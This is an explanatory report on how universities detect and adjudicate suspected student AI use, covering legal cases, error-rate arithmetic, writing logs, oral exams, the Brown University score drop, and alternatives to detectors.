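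The judges used a rule of evidence called *Anscheinsbeweis*, or prima facie proof. If the facts fit a typical pattern, a court may infer the usual cause unless the other side shows a serious possibility of a different one. Courts have long applied this rule to exam cheating, for example when a candidate's answer closely matches the examiners' model answer. It works less well for an essay whose only suspicious feature is its quality, because an applicant who failed last year has good reason to write a better essay this time. In practice the applicant has to explain the improvement, so drafts and other evidence of how he wrote the essay become important to his defence, even though the university made the accusation.

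In 2024, Indian law student Kaustubh Shakkarwar took O.P. Jindal Global University to the Punjab and Haryana High Court after it failed him for an exam answer that it considered 88% AI-generated. The university then changed his result to a pass, and the court closed the case without ruling on the evidence, leaving no precedent on whether a university may rely on such a figure.

### Careful procedures and correct findings

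The outcome of a student's lawsuit is a poor guide to whether she used AI. In the earlier example, a detector correctly flags 800 machine-written essays and wrongly flags 90 that students wrote themselves. Suppose a university confirms all 890 flags without a hearing, one student in ten sues, and a court annuls every finding it reviews. About 80 of the 89 successful students would have used AI. The court would still be right to annul the findings, because the university treated all 89 students unfairly.

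Honest students may be more likely to sue. If half of the honest students and one in ten of the others sued, 45 of the 125 successful students would be honest, or 36%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so Newby's victory alone isn't enough to establish whether Turnitin was wrong about his essay.

Suppose another university gives each of the 890 students an advocate, all of its evidence and a separate appeal, but its panel decides by reading the essays. If the panel is as accurate as the independent reviewer in the earlier calculation, it will find against 520 guilty students and 32 honest ones. A court that reviews only whether the procedure was fair and the reasons were rational could uphold all 552 findings, even though the honest students never got the evidence that might have cleared them.

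The few cases that reach a ruling are also unusual. In 2023–24, the University of Minnesota found 188 students responsible for AI-related dishonesty, according to the radio report quoted in The Cheat Sheet. Newby's family sued over a workshop and a mark on his record, and said they had spent a six-figure sum on legal fees, Resource Assistance USA reports. Yang represented himself in federal court. In February 2025, the judge struck out one of his motions because he had not filed all the required documents (Bryan, 2025, *Haishan Yang v. Hannah Neprash*). The judge added that the motion would probably have failed anyway, as an almost identical one had a week earlier.

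These rulings do give universities reason to change their procedures. Steptoe advises them to treat a detector result as a lead to follow up with the student, and to let students challenge the detector's reliability. Following this advice will probably make a university easier to defend in court, but whether it makes fewer mistakes depends on how its staff follow up. Adelphi could have corrected most of the faults in Newby's case without asking the tutor how Newby wrote the essay, by allowing him an adviser, assigning the appeal to someone other than Lacombe and explaining why it gave the other detectors no weight.

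## Do better review procedures help?

A fairer procedure protects an honest student only if it also helps reviewers recognise honest work. Researchers have tested some proposed changes, mostly outside real misconduct cases, while others are only recommendations. The table lists each proposal and the condition of meaningful review it mainly helps to meet.

| Proposal | Condition it serves | Evidence so far |
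|---|---|---|
| Drafts and writing logs | Information | Tests on volunteers, paid writers and simulated cheating |
| Vivas | Information | Reports from courses and student surveys, without error rates |
| Comparison with supervised work | Information | Statistical analysis of one class |
| Judging before seeing the score | Use of the evidence | Experiments in other fields |
| Written reasons | Use of the evidence | Experiments in other fields |
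| Separate accuser, decider and appeal officer | Authority | A related experiment in another field |
| Auditing false positives by student group | Competence | Recommended |
| Switching detectors off | Time | Adopted by some universities, with little measurement of the effects |
| Changing the assessment | Time | Policies and reports from individual courses |

### Drafts, version histories and writing logs

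A version history gives the reviewer information that the finished essay lacks, and special software can record far more. Grammarly says its Authorship tool labels each word as typed by a person, copied from an AI tool or taken from another source, and lets an instructor replay the drafting. For *NIRVANA* (2026), two writing instructors reviewed similar replays. One student had generated a first draft with ChatGPT and barely changed it, while another had used it mainly for help with grammar, spelling and vocabulary. An instructor could easily miss that difference in the finished essays. But the two instructors reviewed only selected cases, so the exercise doesn't show how often a replay leads to the right conclusion.

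*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) tested whether software can recognise heavy AI use from the timing of edits alone. The researchers used 1,447 recorded sessions of paid writers composing stories and essays with optional suggestions from GPT-3. No public data showed people pasting in a whole AI essay, so Davalos and Zhang simulated 400 sessions in which a writer pastes in nearly everything and then edits lightly. Their classifier recognised almost all of the simulated sessions and mistook only one real session for a simulated one.

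The researchers had defined the cheating themselves, which made it easier to find. The method also covers only one kind of misuse. The real writers kept 93% of the text that GPT-3 inserted, but they accepted it in small pieces, and the classifier often confused their sessions with those of writers who used little or no AI. A student who drafts in another program, dictates her essay or pastes in a template would look much like one who pasted AI text. Davalos and Zhang conclude that a flag from a writing log is grounds for starting a conversation, but not for a finding of misconduct.

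A student who retypes an AI essay leaves no pasted block. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such retyping from typing rhythm. On typists the software had not seen before, their two best models wrongly rejected about 2% of genuine writing and missed about 3% of copied text. Most of those typists came from older experiments in which people retyped a passage. When students instead paraphrased AI answers as they typed, the best model wrongly rejected 17% of the writing they had done alone. The leading text detectors have had far lower false positive rates in recent tests. A model trained only on the older experiments missed 95% of the AI-assisted writing in the newer ones.

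Goldbach, who founded a company that sells writing-process software, is too optimistic in calling the record of drafting "the one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake" (*Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, 2026). Mehta and colleagues generated artificial typing patterns that defeated two of their three models until they trained the models to recognise such patterns. *Humanly* (2026), which presents a tool for tracking the writing process, points out that AI agents can now operate software on a user's behalf.

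The value of a version history therefore depends on how many guilty students can fake one. In the earlier example, a detector flags 800 machine-written essays and 90 honest ones. Suppose four in five of the honest students can show a detailed history of gradual drafting, and one in 20 of the guilty students can fake one. Then 72 honest students and 40 guilty ones will present a convincing history, so a student who does so is probably honest. If one in five guilty students can fake a history, 160 guilty students will present one alongside the 72 honest ones, and a student who does so is still probably guilty.

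In the first of these cases, 18 honest students have no history to show, along with 760 guilty ones. A panel might reasonably find a missing history suspicious, and those 18 would then be suspected because they had worked offline or overwritten a file. A university can reduce their number by telling students at the start of a course how to keep their drafts. A teacher writing for ASCD, an education association, goes further and requires students to give the teaching team edit access to the document for every major project and to account for any text they paste in. This produces better evidence, but it makes every student collect proof of innocence before anyone has accused them.

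Logging is also a form of surveillance. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to pick one person out of a database of 1,000, so a detailed typing log may be enough to identify a student. A university may not need that much detail. Davalos and Zhang's method for computer code worked with snapshots up to 45 seconds apart, and they say any program that saves automatically could provide such data without recording the content. They recommend telling students in advance what the software logs, showing them the same timeline that the instructor sees, and measuring false positives for different groups before using the logs. Second-language writers, for example, may pause more often.

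Reviewers also need time to read the record. In *Editrail* (2026), a study of programming courses, one participant said that keystroke logs and chat transcripts were too complex for busy instructors and teaching assistants. A reviewer may be able to spot 1,500 words appearing at once in a high-speed replay. Working out whether a student developed an argument or copied it in stages takes much longer.

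### Can a viva identify the author?

In a viva, the reviewer can ask for information that is in neither the essay nor the log. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes a course whose instructors questioned students about code that looked suspicious. They asked how the program worked, why the student had chosen that approach and whether another would work, and sometimes set a small variation to solve on the spot. They usually did not let students look at their submitted code, because a student who had copied it could learn enough by reading it to answer. The instructors found this "very telling", but the paper's description of the method does not include how often they were right.

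The same rule could be unfair for a long essay. A student who wrote 3,000 words two months ago may need to reread them before she can explain a choice on page six. But if she is allowed to prepare, a student who had AI write the essay can prepare too. Questions about abandoned ideas, the order of the work or how a source changed the argument may distinguish the two students better than questions about the content, especially when the examiner can compare the answers with drafts.

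In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe an oral final exam that 73 New York University students took with an AI examiner. They introduced it after finding that many students could not explain a single decision in their own submitted projects. They argue that students can't improvise consistent answers about work they did not do. However, the exam tested understanding and did not measure how well the answers showed who had done the work. Understanding doesn't settle authorship, because a student can understand an essay that AI wrote or fail to explain one she wrote herself.

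Computing teachers have noticed the second problem. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) summarises an online workshop that 73 people joined in July 2026. Some participants said that students had broken down when asked "what if" questions about projects they had done themselves. A poor answer could mean that the student didn't understand the work or couldn't express what she knew.

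Suppose 90% of honest students and 30% of guilty ones would pass a viva about a flagged essay. In the example, 81 honest students and 240 guilty ones would pass, so a flagged student who passed would still probably be guilty. Suppose the panel also required a convincing version history, and one in 20 guilty students could fake it. About 65 of the 81 honest students and 12 of the 240 guilty ones would then pass both checks, so a student who passed both would very probably be honest. This assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent. They may not be, because a student who spent two evenings retyping an AI essay in stages might have learned enough to pass the viva.

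Real error rates could be higher or lower than these invented ones. An experiment could measure them by having some students write an essay and giving others an AI-written essay to study. Examiners would then question all the students without knowing who had written their own essay. The experiment would need to include second-language speakers and students with anxiety, because the average error rate could be low even if the rate for one of these groups was high.

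The New York exam suggests how students might experience such questioning. In the first class, 83% of survey respondents found it more stressful than a written exam, and only 33% considered the examiner fair. The AI often asked several questions at once and interrupted students who had paused to think. The researchers then had it ask fewer questions at a time and allow longer pauses, and they replaced a harsh voice. In the next class, 63% of respondents found the exam more stressful than a written one, and 56% considered the examiner fair. Different students took the second exam, so the changes may not account for the whole improvement, but the results suggest that an examiner's conduct affects how students experience the questioning.

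Some students who already had special arrangements for anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than ordinary exams, but one international student who knew the material had difficulty "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Everyone in the class had to take this exam. A student facing a misconduct charge has more reason to be nervous, and the university has more reason to offer written questions in advance, time to think and a chance to answer in writing afterwards.

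Vivas also take time. One examiner would need 445 hours to question all 890 flagged students at 30 minutes each, the average for the second class in New York, not counting preparation or notes. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) adds that vivas are subjective and hard to check afterwards unless someone keeps a full transcript. The transcript helps only if someone consults it. In one of the ombudsman's cases, a panel misreported a viva even though it had the transcript.

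### The fall in scores at Brown University

Supervised work lets a reviewer compare a student's submission with what the student can write unaided. A university could keep a short essay that each student wrote in class, or build a profile of her writing from several assignments, as Garland suggests. The conditions need to be similar, because a student writing by hand for an hour will produce a different text from one who has two weeks, a library and a spell checker. A profile based on unsupervised assignments may already contain AI text.

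Exam marks seem easier to compare than writing style, and a 2026 dispute at Brown University shows how far they can serve as evidence. After a campus shooting in December 2025, the economics professor Roberto Serrano let students take a midterm at home for the first time. They had 11 hours for a two-hour exam and were not supposed to use books or notes. The average was 96 out of 100, although Serrano had set a harder exam than in earlier years, when averages ranged from 65 to 80.

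Serrano then announced a supervised final exam. Of 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final. The other 59 averaged 48.8 on the final, down from 95.7 on the midterm. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI and took the matter to the university's Academic Code Committee, which called it "a wake-up call", according to Fortune (2026).

A lower average has many possible explanations. The final might have been harder, students had less time, and some may have been anxious in a supervised room so soon after the shooting. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, therefore looked at how each student's midterm and final scores were related. If the final had just been harder for everyone, most students should have lost a similar number of points, and the students who did best on the midterm should still have tended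 to do best on the final.

The two scores were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean a perfect relationship and 0 none. Individual changes ranged from a gain of four points to a loss of 100. Topaz and Bahl shuffled the final scores among the students 100,000 times and found that random pairings often produced a correlation at least as far from zero. Their test would usually have detected a relationship as strong as the innocent explanations predict, but it could easily have missed a weak one.

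They also simulated classes in which nobody cheated, allowing generously for a harder exam, anxiety and the advantages of working at home. The simulations predicted correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Even when students could improve or decline by very different amounts, fewer than 1% of the simulated classes looked like Serrano's.

Because 54 of the 59 midterm scores were above 90, the midterm showed little difference between students, which could itself weaken the correlation with the final. Topaz and Bahl allowed for this by capping simulated scores at 100, and the expected correlation remained well above the real one. However, the simulated classes didn't match the real midterm exactly. In their main simulation of classes with the same two averages, about half of the midterm scores were perfect, compared with 39% in the real class.

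The analysis makes several innocent explanations unlikely, but it does not prove that students used AI. Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which nobody cheated and the final tested unrelated knowledge, and up to 41% of these classes resembled the real one. Students copying from each other could also have produced the pattern. The marks alone cannot distinguish these causes or show how many students were involved.

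They are even less useful against one student. Fifty-seven of the 59 students lost at least ten points, so a panel that treated such a drop as proof would have found almost the entire class guilty. Some losses are normal when supervision begins. Topaz and Bahl cite a study of two online courses in which average exam scores were 10 to 20 points lower with webcam monitoring than in earlier unsupervised classes. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to cheating, but some students may have done worse because the camera made them nervous.

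The exam papers provided better evidence about individuals. According to The Brown Daily Herald (2026), one question had a short, direct proof, but many students gave a convoluted one that ChatGPT also produced. Students who often studied together had submitted identical papers with the same mistakes. A reviewer could ask each student to explain the proof. If two papers match, she would also need to find out whether both students used AI or one copied from the other.

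Serrano cancelled the midterm for everyone and made the final worth 80% of the course grade. This did not single out any student for punishment, but any honest student with a good mark lost it because of what others may have done. Topaz and Bahl think evidence about a whole class can be used to judge an exam but not to punish an individual student.

### Changing how reviewers decide

Other proposals would change how reviewers use the evidence they already have. For example, a reviewer could judge the essay and drafts before seeing the detector's score, so that the score cannot influence her reading. The education experiments described earlier did not test this, so the nearest evidence comes from other fields.

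Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they liked the procedure less. A university that adopts a procedure like these should therefore not judge it by how convenient staff find it.

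Hiding the score from a misconduct reviewer does little if she receives only flagged essays, because she already knows the result. An administrator would have to mix in essays that the detector had not flagged, which doubles the reading if the two groups are the same size. Even then, the same formal wording that triggered the detector may make her suspicious. Hiding the score is most useful if she also judges process evidence or a viva before she learns it.

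Explanations can help when they make an AI's mistakes easy to check. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, such explanations made people less likely to accept a simulated AI's mistakes. A link to a matching source makes a similarity score easier to check, but highlighted sentences do not do the same for an AI score. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, to test whether context and a short reason help teachers reject wrong grades. They planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers, including a group that sees no AI suggestion, which their earlier experiment lacked. The registry lists no results, and the trial again concerns grades rather than authorship.

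Besides leaving a record, written reasons might make a reviewer more careful if she knows someone will read them. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a simulated flying task made fewer errors of automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The study did not test written reasons. A reviewer can still decide on instinct and find reasons later. To make that harder, a university could ask her to record a provisional view before she sees the score and then explain any change.

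Another proposal is to have different people accuse the student, decide the case and hear the appeal. At Adelphi, one officer decided both the case and the appeal. Separate roles let someone overturn a colleague's decision without having to admit a mistake of their own. But a second person is not necessarily an independent check. In a related flying experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone.

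Those crews worked together and saw the same instruments, but an appeal officer can work from a different file. She could read the drafts and the student's account before she sees the detector report and the panel's reasons. She would also need the power to decide who wrote the essay, which she lacks under many appeal rules. Small colleges may have to borrow staff to separate the roles.

### Testing the detector on earlier students' work

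Reviewers can interpret a flag better if they know how often the detector is wrong about similar students and assignments. The audit that Garland recommends could measure this for each group, but a university would need many essays from before ChatGPT. If a detector flags ten of 1,000 honest essays from one group, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. If it flags one of 100, also 1%, the true rate could be between almost zero and about 5%. A university might therefore be able to check a large group such as international students but learn little about autistic students in one department. It would also have to link essays to sensitive information about disability or language, which requires a lawful basis and good security.

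If an audit finds a high error rate, the university has to act on it. It could stop using the detector for that kind of assignment or set the threshold much higher for everyone. Raising the threshold only for the affected group would be hard to defend, because the university would be treating students with identical scores differently. Warning reviewers that a score is "less reliable for some students" would be easier, but the warning is little use to reviewers who have no other evidence.

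### Switching the detector off

A university can also stop using AI detectors. Vanderbilt and Australian Catholic University have switched off Turnitin's, and Goldbach reports that Indiana University's Kelley School of Business does not approve detection tools because it considers them "highly unreliable". *The Case Against AI Detectors*, published by an initiative at Bowdoin College, cites bias against second-language writers, distrust in the classroom and research in which repeated scans of the same text gave very different scores.

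Universities' written policies often lean the same way. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, examined 55 policy documents from universities and other bodies. Only 23 stated a position on detectors; 16 of those rejected them and one required them. These numbers don't show what share of universities have stopped using detectors, because nearly half of the documents were British, some institutions contributed several, and about ten concerned publishing rather than student work.

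Switching the detector off saves the time that staff spend on its flags and removes its false positives, but it also removes its correct flags. Instructors will still suspect some students without it. The admissions officers in the earlier experiment suspected about a third of the essays that GPTZero classified as human. If instructors investigated every such suspicion, many more honest students would face questions than with a detector that has a 1% false positive rate.

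However, instructors do not investigate everything they suspect. In the Reading experiment, markers who had no detector and had not been told to look for AI raised concerns about only four of 63 AI-written answers. At that rate, they would question about 60 of the 1,000 students with AI-written essays in the earlier example, compared with the 800 that the detector flags. A university that switches off its detector may therefore make fewer false accusations mainly because it makes fewer accusations overall.

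Some instructors may also replace the official detector with a free website, as the teacher in Maryland did in a district that advised against such tools. Others may lower a mark without explanation. A university should therefore ban private scans and unexplained deductions when it switches off its own detector. To find out whether the change helped, it would need to compare referrals, outcomes, complaints and marks before and after, and check a sample of work for unreported AI use.

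### Students who buy their scores first

A new market in AI-detector scores gives universities another reason to reconsider detectors. Moorhouse and Jia (2026), two academics in Hong Kong, report in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that for a few dollars, students can buy a score from the same detector their university uses. Sellers offer single reports, bulk purchases and subscriptions on popular shopping sites, and many raise their prices when final essays are due. Some students check an essay repeatedly, revising it until the score seems safe.

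Nobody knows how many students do this. Moorhouse and Jia believed the practice was becoming common, based on the number of sellers and on conversations with students and colleagues. Its effect on the reliability of flags depends on which students buy the reports. If half of the 800 guilty students in the example edited their essays until the detector missed them, and no honest students did, 400 correct flags and 90 false ones would remain. The share of flags that are right would fall from 90% to 82%, even though the detector and its false positive rate had not changed. If honest students also bought reports, some of the 90 false flags would disappear too.

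Honest buyers still face problems beyond the expense. Moorhouse and Jia say students now treat revision as a way to lower a score, and some deliberately add grammatical mistakes. The seller may also have left a copy of the essay in the plagiarism database, which would make the student's own submission look copied. Comments from dissatisfied customers suggest this has happened. If a panel later inspects the version history, it may find dozens of sentences rewritten just before the deadline, which could mean the student was disguising AI text or trying to protect her own work from a false flag.

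Moorhouse and Jia want vendors to shut down this trade and universities to explain what the scores mean and how they use them. A clear explanation might reassure some students. But as long as a high score can lead to a misconduct case, students have an incentive to find out theirs in advance.

### Assessments with less at stake on authorship

The remaining option is to reduce the number of marks that depend on who wrote an unsupervised text, either by supervising more work or by allowing AI and assessing something else. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (2026) reports that Princeton began supervising all in-class exams on 1 July 2026, for the first time since it introduced its honour code in 1893. Take-home finals there had already fallen from 168 to 49 in a year, according to Topaz and Bahl.

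Ansari finds good support for redesigning assessment only when the redesign includes a way to confirm what a student can do. Setting tasks that current AI tools handle badly just delays the problem. One participant in Akbar and colleagues' workshop thought AI-resistant programming assignments were no longer possible, and another thought they would last perhaps a semester. A supervised task shows what a student can do alone, while an open task shows how well she works with the available tools. In Ansari's sample, 21 of the 55 documents mentioned oral checks or process evidence, but a written policy doesn't show that staff use them.

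A programming course with 700 students shows what can go wrong if a university changes only the assignment. According to Akbar and colleagues, the instructor replaced graded code with an open project in which students explained their design in writing and on video. Half the class produced work at or above the usual standard, but more students failed the supervised tests. The instructor believed they had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning", not that they were cheating. Because the course had kept those tests, she could see the problem without accusing anyone. Grading the projects also took an enormous amount of time.

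More supervision also has drawbacks for learning. Students cannot research and revise a long argument in a three-hour exam, and Goldbach warns that oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably. A course can keep its essays but give them less weight, or add a short conversation with every student about their essay. Because everyone has the conversation, it doesn't begin as an accusation, but a large course may not have enough staff for it.

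Assigning fewer unsupervised essays would also make an honest student less likely to be falsely flagged. If each essay carries an independent 1% risk, as assumed earlier, going from 30 essays to ten would lower her chance of at least one false flag from 26% to just under 10%. If each essay also counts for less of her grade, a wrongful zero would lower that grade less, although a misconduct finding could still remain on her record.
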